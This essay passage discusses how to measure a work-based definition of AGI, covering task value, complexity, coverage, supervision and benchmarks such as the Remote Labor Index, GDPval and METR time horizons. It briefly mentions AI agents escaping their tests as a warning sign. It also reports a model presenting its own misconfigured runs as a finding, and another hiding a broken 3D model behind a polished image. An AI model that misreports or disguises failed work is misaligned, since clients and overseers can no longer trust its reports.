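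Irving's comparison is a good answer to the claim that the concept of AGI was always empty, but it explains only part of the confusion. Agreeing on a boundary would not resolve the rest, because a system can do a lot of useful work and still lack some human mental abilities or be poor at learning. Work, mental abilities and learning looked like a single goal when AGI was far off, but people who need to make plans now have to say which one they mean.

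Irving (2026) doesn't think this vagueness makes AI any less dangerous, and in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. If the danger is anywhere near as great as Irving believes, governments can't wait until AGI has been identified and will have to act on narrower warning signs, such as AI agents that escape from their tests.

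## How to make the four conditions measurable

A government can act on a warning sign only if somebody can measure it. Each of the four conditions (high value, complexity, breadth across domains and minimal supervision) has at least one workable measure, though every measure is incomplete.

### What the work is worth

The most direct measure of value is the price of a job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure in a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The professionals who did the projects reported what each one cost. The average was about $633, the median was $200, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000.

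Because project prices vary so much, a system's score can depend heavily on whether testers count projects or dollars. Suppose a system completes 50 projects worth $200 each and fails one worth $10,000. It has completed 98 per cent of the projects but only 50 per cent of the work by value. Mazeika and colleagues report both measures. Their automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, and "dollars earned" is the total price of those projects.

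Another measure, "autoflation", is the percentage by which the total cost of a set of projects falls if buyers use AI wherever it succeeds at a lower cost. If a set contains a $200 project and an $800 project, and AI can do only the smaller one, for $10, the total cost falls from $1,000 to $810. Autoflation is then 19 per cent, although the automation rate is 50 per cent. The formula excludes what the buyer spent trying AI on the larger project and finding that it failed.

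Prices also vary for reasons that have little to do with the work. A designer in Zurich will usually charge more than one in Manila for the same logo. And a price can be far below what is at stake, as when an engineer charges $200 to check a calculation that a roof's safety depends on.

A tester can use wages to value the much larger amount of work that nobody sells by the project, by multiplying an occupation's hours by its hourly pay. But a wage covers all of a job's tasks together. A hospital pays a nurse for a shift, and its accounts don't show how much of that pay is for paperwork and how much for noticing that a patient looks worse. Dividing the wage among tasks by time spent treats every hour as equally valuable, which probably overstates the value of the paperwork.

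When work has no price or wage, researchers can estimate one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic used real job postings to estimate what the work in each session would have cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic considers these prices too coarse to take literally and uses them mainly to compare tasks, so they would be a poor basis for a dollar threshold.

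### How complex the work is

The usual measure of a task's complexity is the time a person needs to complete it. Projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses human completion times to calculate a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent.

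How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for each task. People mostly do tasks they specialise in, so they would usually have been faster than the model estimated. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the time saved is probably too high.

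A long task isn't necessarily complex. Typing up 500 paper invoices might take a week, but a mistake on one invoice doesn't affect the next. Testers can measure complexity by counting the steps that depend on earlier ones. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reviews several such measures, including the number of steps in a plan, the levels of subtasks, and the number of goals a system has to balance. But people can divide the same work in different ways, so booking a flight could count as one step or thirty.

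Neither time nor steps shows how many decisions the instructions leave open. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic rates this separately. Its example is "Translate this paragraph into French", which hands over the whole task but leaves the AI little to decide, though a literary paragraph might leave more. A tester could measure this by asking people in the field to list the decisions that a brief leaves to the worker.

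### Why long tasks need very reliable steps

Dependent steps make a task difficult even for a system that rarely makes mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps only about 37 per cent of the time, and 200 steps 13 per cent of the time. To complete 100 steps 90 per cent of the time, it needs a success rate of 99.9 per cent on each step, which means a tenth as many mistakes. It could also reach 90 per cent by catching and correcting nine out of ten mistakes before they did any harm.

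Real agents don't follow this formula closely. As tasks get longer, success falls faster than predicted for some models and more slowly for others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33 per cent on tasks about four times as long, but the model managed only 22.2 per cent. The paper's explanation is that an agent tends to stick with a wrong assumption once it has made one. But the average for all ten models fell only from 76.3 to 50.5 per cent, while the formula gives about 34 per cent if applied to the average.

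A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a system has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal mistake in each hour on half of tasks, and a 50 per cent chance on the other half. It will succeed on 72.5 per cent of one-hour tasks and 44 per cent of four-hour tasks, with nearly all of the four-hour successes coming from the easier half. If the hourly risk were the same for every task, the same one-hour success rate would lead to only 28 per cent success on four-hour tasks. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, although the hourly risk is constant within each half.

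The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task, then concluded in 2026 that the risk probably falls during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curves behind such conclusions can't rule out a rising risk. Running each task several times can help, because it shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

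Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models. Each model did a task at two lengths, with the same first steps in both. In all four, the models did worse on those first steps when the task was twice as long. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of data they had to read. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to paid work. But if a step becomes harder inside a longer job, testers can't work out a system's success rate on long jobs from its performance on short ones, so they need to test it on full-length jobs.

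The required success rate also has a large effect on the time horizon. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a system with a 50 per cent horizon of nine hours has an 80 per cent horizon of two and a quarter hours and a 90 per cent horizon of one hour. A company could truthfully say this system can do a day's work or an hour's work, depending on which success rate it used.

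### Coverage of the economy's work

To measure breadth, a tester needs a list of domains. Anthropic sorts users of Claude Code into the 23 major occupational groups in the official American classification, while the freelance marketplace Upwork has 64 categories of work. On Anthropic's list, all software jobs fall into one group, so a system that could do only those jobs would cover one domain. On a list that separated web development from data science, the same system would cover several.

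Lassiter and Bent describe a scale by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that has five levels of generality rather than a simple division into narrow and general. The levels range from mastering a single task, such as one game, to doing every human cognitive task. The fourth level requires success in most domains of human cognitive work, so it also depends on which domains people list.

Weighting each domain by its value makes the result less sensitive to the list. Coverage is the share of work, by value, on which a system reaches a required success rate. For task groups with values *v* and unaided success rates *p*, coverage at a required rate *r* is

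C(r) = (sum of v for groups where p ≥ r) / (sum of v for all groups)

The unaided success rate is the share of attempts in which a system delivers acceptable work with no human help after the brief. Results from ordinary use are a poor guide to this rate. In Anthropic's sample from November 2025, Claude succeeded on 67 per cent of tasks in its chat product, where people could correct it as they went, but on 49 per cent of single requests sent by customers' software. Anthropic suggests that conversation may have raised the success rate in chat, though the two sets of tasks also differed.

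Consider an invented economy with five kinds of work.

| Task group | Share of wages (per cent) | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 15 | 0.92 |
| Customer enquiries | 25 | 0.80 |
| Software | 30 | 0.70 |
| Sales negotiation | 10 | 0.20 |
| Design | 20 | 0.40 |

If the required success rate is 0.5, bookkeeping, customer enquiries and software all count, so coverage is 70 per cent. If it is 0.9, only bookkeeping counts and coverage is 15 per cent. Two people can therefore describe the same system as doing most of the economy's work or less than a sixth of it, depending on the success rate they require.

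The total also depends on what the tester leaves out. Suppose the table covers only work done at a computer, and in-person work, at which the system always fails, makes up half of all wages. Including in-person work then lowers coverage at 0.5 from 70 to 35 per cent, which is no longer "most" work. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work (such as local photography), work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and projects that require dealing with people. They kept 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so a perfect score would not directly measure performance in the other 41, or in jobs that nobody offers to freelancers.

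How finely the tester divides the work can also affect coverage. Suppose half of the software work in the table is routine and the system always succeeds at it, while its success rate on the other half is 0.4. The average is still 0.7, but if the tester treats the two halves as separate groups, coverage at 0.5 falls from 70 to 55 per cent and coverage at 0.9 rises from 15 to 30 per cent. A company that could choose the groups after seeing the results could raise or lower its score as it liked.

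Anthropic avoids a cut-off when it estimates how much of each occupation Claude can perform. It weights each task by its importance in the job and multiplies that weight by Claude's success rate. The same method gives the invented economy a score of about 65 per cent. This score doesn't jump when one group crosses a threshold, but it can hide unreliability. A system that succeeded half the time at everything would score 50 per cent, though no employer could leave it to do any job unsupervised. Publishing coverage at several success rates is more informative.

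A high required success rate also takes many jobs to check. If a system completes 46 of 50 bookkeeping jobs, its measured rate is 92 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 81 to 97 per cent. Even 460 successes in 500 jobs would leave a range of roughly 89 to 94 per cent. A few dozen jobs therefore provide very little support for a claim of 90 per cent reliability.

### Scales of autonomy

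Researchers have ranked degrees of supervision for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for people operating undersea machines remotely. Engineers later made a similar scale for self-driving cars. "Levels of AGI" bases its scale on the AI's role, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the person's role.

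| Level | AI's role in "Levels of AGI" | Person's role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool: does minor parts of a task that a person controls | Operator: plans the work and directs the agent |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work, but only on request | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Collaborator: works with a person as an equal | Consultant: provides expertise and preferences while the agent leads |
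| 4 | Expert: leads, while a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Approver: steps in only if the agent gets stuck or proposes something risky |
| 5 | Agent: works with full autonomy | Observer: can watch, and can switch the agent off |

"Minimal supervision" is probably closest to the fourth level of Feng's scale. But the scale doesn't limit how often the agent may ask for approval, so a person counts as an approver whether they approve three actions a day or three hundred. Feng and colleagues also worry about "meaningless approvals", where the person agrees to everything without paying attention.

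These scales describe how a person and an AI work together, which is partly a design choice. An agent allowed to run without interruption would be at the top of Feng's scale even if all of its work were useless. A level of autonomy is therefore informative only alongside the agent's success rate at that level.

The scales also assume one person and one agent. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that a single scale can't classify someone who runs many agents at once. Twenty agents that each need three minutes of attention an hour take up all of one person's time, even though each agent seems almost independent.

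### Counting human help

A more precise measure is the intervention rate, which Lassiter and Bent give in two forms. One is the share of tasks in which a person intervenes at all, and the other is the number of interventions divided by the number of steps. Both count a single click the same as an afternoon of rewriting.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The success rate on their hardest tasks also doubled, so they were probably not just checking less carefully. But people still made most of the important choices. In Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

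Experienced users of Claude Code supervise it differently from new ones. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people who have used it 750 times. Yet experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns rather than 5. (A turn is the work between a user's message and the next pause.) They seem to have replaced routine approvals with interruptions when something goes wrong. Testers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether experienced users supervise less, depending on whether they counted approvals or interruptions.

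Turn length is no better as a measure, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so can wrongly look less autonomous. The median turn was about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures also aren't comparable with METR's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for the task, not the time the AI spends on it.

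Human minutes per task is the closest measure of what "minimal supervision" should mean, but it is hard to get from usage records. A gap between two messages could mean that somebody was reviewing the agent's work or taking a break. Checking can also take longer than anything else. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, by August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for human input caused 80 per cent of the delays in sessions. This shows that human attention was scarce, but not necessarily that work suffered. Hochstein (2026)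 points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

All of these figures measure the supervision that people gave, which may be more than the system needed. In a VentureBeat survey, the share of companies that let agents make some changes to live software without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). The agents are unlikely to have become much worse in a month. Managers may have become more cautious, or different companies may have answered.

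Data on company spending has the same limitation. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of weekly business AI use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of company card purchases. He reasonably concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. But the spending data would look the same whether or not an employee who starts a job on Friday morning has to touch it again.

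To find out how much supervision a system needs, testers have to vary it. They could give the system similar jobs with two hours of help, 20 minutes of help and none, and see where its success rate starts to fall. They would also have to specify who provides the help, because ten minutes from an expert may help more than an hour from a beginner. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, novices at a task achieved success backed by firm evidence, such as passing software tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, while people with at least intermediate knowledge did so in 28 to 33 per cent.

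### When it pays to delegate

People often hand work to an AI that still needs a lot of supervision, because doing so can save time even if it fails often. Suppose a job takes a person *T* hours. Briefing the AI and checking its work takes *b* hours, the AI succeeds with probability *p*, and the person redoes every failure from the beginning. The expected human time is

b + (1 − p) × T

For a 10-hour job with two hours of briefing and checking, a success rate of 60 per cent gives an expected human time of 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 hours, and delegation saves four hours on average. At 16 per cent, the expected time is 2 + 0.84 × 10 = 10.4 hours, so the person would save time by working alone. The two options take equal time at a success rate of 20 per cent, which is the briefing and checking time (*b*) divided by the length of the job (*T*).

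A system can therefore be worth using even if it needs far more than "minimal supervision". In the 60 per cent case, the person still spends six hours on every job, and would spend two even if the AI never failed. If briefing and checking took a fifth of the usual time in every part of the invented economy, it would be worth delegating 90 per cent of the work by wages, which is everything except sales negotiation. But the system covers only 15 per cent of the work at a success rate of 0.9. So a company whose staff delegate almost everything can't conclude that the AI could do the work without them.

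In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By October, OpenAI's coding agents were completing, without human intervention, an estimated 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An agent with that success rate would fail nearly two times in three, but on six-hour tasks it would still save time on average if briefing and checking took less than about two hours per task.

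The calculation assumes that the person takes over after the AI fails once. Suppose instead that the two hours consist of one hour of briefing and one of checking, and the person lets the AI try again before taking over. If the second attempt also has a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected human time falls from 6 hours to 4. But if the AI always fails again after failing once, the second attempt only adds an hour of checking, and the expected time rises to 6.4 hours. Many jobs may be closer to this second case. Zhao cites a finding that in 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent.

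It also assumes that the person notices every failure. If they miss one failure in five, they redo fewer jobs, and their expected time falls from 6 hours to 5.2. Delegation then looks more efficient, but 8 per cent of all jobs reach the customer with a serious fault. A test of supervision therefore needs independent judges to check the work, as well as a measure of the person's time.

### A definition with every choice fixed

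A work-based definition can set all of these quantities in advance. For example, it could count a system as AGI if, under the rules below, its coverage is at least 80 per cent at a required success rate of 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, and others could be reasonable for different purposes.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Work included | Paid jobs in the United States in 2025 that a person could do entirely through a computer, including calls and meetings |
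| Value | Total 2025 wages for each group of jobs. Testers also publish coverage as a share of all American wages, including those for in-person work |
| Complexity | Each job takes a skilled worker at least four hours, has steps that depend on earlier ones, and leaves some decisions open |
| Task groups | 100 groups, which testers publish before they test any system |
| Breadth | Coverage of at least 50 per cent within every major occupational group that accounts for 1 per cent or more of the included wages |
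| Acceptable work | At least two of three experts in the field, who don't know whether a person or an AI did the job, judge that a reasonable client would accept it |
| Reliability | A group counts if the system succeeds on at least 465 of 500 new jobs, which makes a true rate below 90 per cent very unlikely |
| Supervision | A client with ordinary knowledge of the field spends no more than 5 per cent of the skilled worker's time on the brief and the final check together, and nobody helps in between |
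| System | The same model and scaffold for every job, which the developer finishes before testers choose the jobs |
| Cost | Running the system costs no more than the skilled worker's wages |

On a 10-hour job, the client could spend half an hour briefing the system and checking its work. If the system succeeded 90 per cent of the time and people redid its failures, the expected human time would be an hour and a half, compared with six hours in the delegation example. The system in the invented economy, which covers 15 per cent of the work at that success rate, would not qualify.

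Such a test would need 50,000 jobs, 500 in each of 100 groups. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work, so at that price the jobs would cost about $2 million. The testers would also have to pay three experts to judge every result.

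## What tests on real paid work show

Existing tests of paid work cover far fewer than 50,000 jobs, and the same model can look almost ready to replace professionals on one test and almost useless to them on another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.5 per cent on a public set of office tasks and 8.3 per cent on a set of freelance projects. The scores differ largely because the testers chose different work.

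### Whole freelance projects

In the Remote Labor Index, an AI agent receives the brief and files for a freelance project that a professional has already finished. It must deliver the complete result, such as a set of architectural drawings or an animated advertisement, and nobody answers questions or corrects it while it works. Trained judges then compare the two versions and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring projects against detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so their judges assess each project as a whole.

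In October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so 15.8 per cent probably understates what the best systems can do now.

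Some of the rise may come from better equipment. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, which it operated by clicking and typing. The testers also added a second AI agent as a critic, which opened the finished files, took screenshots and checked them against the brief. The first agent kept revising until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. No human takes part in this process, so it doesn't count as supervision. Because the models and the equipment changed together, it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

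The testers also gave Fable 5 a larger budget, $150 per project compared with $50 for the other two models, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text and would otherwise have run out of money on too many projects. That is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a buyer also cares about cost. If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget every time, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average price of $633 for a professional. The real figure should be lower, because the testers set the limit so that most projects would finish within it. A buyer could also save money by using AI only for the kinds of project it usually gets right.

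With only 240 projects, luck affects the score too. A system with 38 successes could plausibly have a true success rate from 12 to 21 per cent. But the rise from six successes to 38 is too large to be explained by luck.

The judges' reliability is harder to assess. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time, but this is only limited evidence of reliability because nearly all of the early work failed. Two judges who each accepted 2.5 per cent of the projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. The judges also know which version is the AI's, because they are given the professional's version as the reference, and this could make them harsher or kinder to the AI's work.

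### Why an AI judge overstated success

One architecture client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking image of the room that it had made with an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D file to see that the model the image was supposed to show was a crude, malformed block.

Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files in the proper programs and decides whether a client would accept them. The Center adjusted the pass mark until the AI judge accepted about 3 per cent of the work from four earlier systems, which matched the human judges. On two newer models, the AI judge overstated success by more than a factor of two. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for human judges, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with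 8.3 per cent. Its figures would have put both models above the score that human judges gave Fable 5.

The AI judge did put the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help a developer see whether a new version is better than the last. But its scores can't show whether a system has crossed a threshold, because that depends on the absolute score. According to the Center, the judge misses faults because judging requires operating professional software well, one of the things AI agents do worst. If so, the critic agent probably misses some of the same faults. Newer models may also produce work that looks more polished without being more usable, and a pass mark based on cruder work would then be too lenient.

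### Office tasks from 44 occupations

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the economy. Experienced professionals wrote its tasks from their own work. Other professionals then compared an AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with an expert's, without knowing which was which. OpenAI published the first results in September 2025. The graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert's on just under half of the tasks.

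More recent scores come from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI. It runs models on OpenAI's public tasks and on a private, extended set. The table also shows the two models' scores on the Remote Labor Index.

| Model | GDPval, public tasks (per cent) | GDPval, Mercor's extended tasks (per cent) | Remote Labor Index (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 15.8 |
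| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | – |

Every model does worse on the private tasks, and Grok 4.6 loses 24 points. The private tasks may be harder, but that alone wouldn't easily explain why Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the private ones. Other developers' training, or Anthropic's training of its other models, seems to have fitted the public tasks more closely. Mercor sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when public benchmarks look unreliable, but its explanation is plausible because anyone can download the public tasks.

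Even the private scores are four to seven times as high as the same models' scores on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's graders and the index's judges both count a tie with the professional as a success, so the difference probably comes mostly from the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Most of these tasks result in documents, which language models are good at producing. The index's freelance projects more often require a 3D model, a video or a piece of music. The average project also took a professional more than twice as long as the average task in earlier benchmarks of this kind.

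GDPval measures how well AI can help with parts of a job. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can take over a complete commission, which is much closer to what a work-based definition of AGI requires. A financial analyst who hands over one spreadsheet may get good work back, but a client who orders a whole product design will usually be disappointed.

Agents' weakness with professional software may not last. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can operate a desktop computer as a person would, by clicking through programs and filling in forms. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. Better mouse control would help an agent model the bathroom in 3D, but not recognise a bad design.

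### One organisation's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its staff mark the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100 per cent means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, each meeting 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work, so the score doesn't mean that the systems did about two-thirds of their tasks perfectly.

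Some of the faults were serious. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a chart, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while a human designer produced a clean, simple one.

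Hong and colleagues warn that AI isn't necessarily 65 per cent of the way to automating the work, because models may meet the easy criteria first. They found that AI could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. Anyone who receives such work has to find every mistake before fixing it, and some, like Astra's, are easy to miss.

The average also leaves out one success. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. If a test had five tasks averaging 65 per cent and a sixth scoring 100, dropping the sixth would lower the average from 71 to 65. A test that keeps removing solved tasks can therefore show little progress while AI does more and more of the office's work. Publishing the number of removed tasks next to the score would be better.

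A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested those two models and four others. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch is a single small organisation that specialises in AI, so these results may not carry over to an insurance office or a hospital. But its staff know what good work looks like in their own jobs, which is an advantage over hired judges.

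### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, AI research and cybersecurity. The agent works without human help, and a program usually checks whether it succeeded. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's measure in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed experts on the same tasks that they gave to AI.

METR then fits its success curve, a logistic curve with a 50 per cent horizon of *h* hours and a slope of β, to each agent's results. Rearranging the curve's formula gives the horizon *t* at any other success rate *P*:

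t = h × ((1 − P) / P)^(1/β)

For an 80 per cent success rate, (1 − *P*) / *P* is one quarter, so an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 10 hours if β is 1, but only about 4 hours if β is 0.6.

GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeded half the time, was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An employer who could recognise the first third in advance could rely on the system for those tasks, despite its poor average.

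METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any eight-hour piece of professional work. Its human testers start with no knowledge of the project, as a new employee would, and someone who knows the project might need much less time. Its tasks also have unusually clear instructions and definite tests of success. The agents did substantially worse when METR had their work judged as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

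### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours by March. She had joined METR since making the prediction, and she cautioned against taking the estimate literally because the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had passed so many tasks that too few remained to show where it would start to fail. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

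Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone finished. METR has therefore had to estimate how long some tasks would take people instead of timing them.

Errors in those human times matter a lot for a threshold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about them. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who struggled for hours and failed. Including the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two testers would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. But their doubling time hardly changes, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect their growth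 rate. METR's data are thus better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether it has reached a threshold such as a 40-hour horizon.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

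The update also covers work that no program can mark. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a design can just pass and still be of no use to METR. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these two are closer to the decisions that senior staff make, but judges may disagree about the right answer, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

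### When longer work isn't harder

The time horizon is based on the assumption that work which takes people longer is also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested this assumption on the Remote Labor Index and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

The reason seems to be that projects differ in more important ways than length. A skilled musician can quickly transcribe a short recording, and a person can soon tell whether a video game is fun, but current models do both badly. The same models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. If the short projects include more music and the long ones more programming, success can rise with length, even if long programming projects are harder than short ones.

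A single time horizon for all remote work would therefore make little sense. If a system succeeds at 16 per cent of projects whatever their length, it has no 50 per cent horizon, because its success rate never reaches 50 per cent. If its success rate rises with length, the formula can even imply that the system will do better on a sufficiently long job than on a short one.

The assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes a human is also imperfect for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without making this assumption. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For longer tasks, the relationship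 was close to what METR assumes.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff give coding agents real research work, which offers a check on results from METR's tidier tasks. In October 2026, according to EconoTimes, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Success also varied widely by kind of task between August and mid-October, when agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved watching a model's training for problems but only 25 per cent of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

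These figures imply a much shorter horizon than METR's. The agents also completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours. If the typical tasks in the two groups would take a person about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a β of 0.66, a 50 per cent horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes. Two data points can't show whether the curve fits, and the 80 per cent horizon depends on extending it to much shorter tasks. Even so, 2.2 hours is far below a working week.

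In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a similar gap. At an 80 per cent success rate, he calculates that time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for the same models on internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do in practice.

His comparison has weaknesses. He estimated the models' horizons from Epoch's general capability index instead of using METR's measurements of them. OpenAI's staff may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete as described, and they can step in when the agent would have managed alone. Both would make the agents look worse than they are. OpenAI says the tasks its researchers delegate may have changed between March and October, so the increase may not be due to progress alone.

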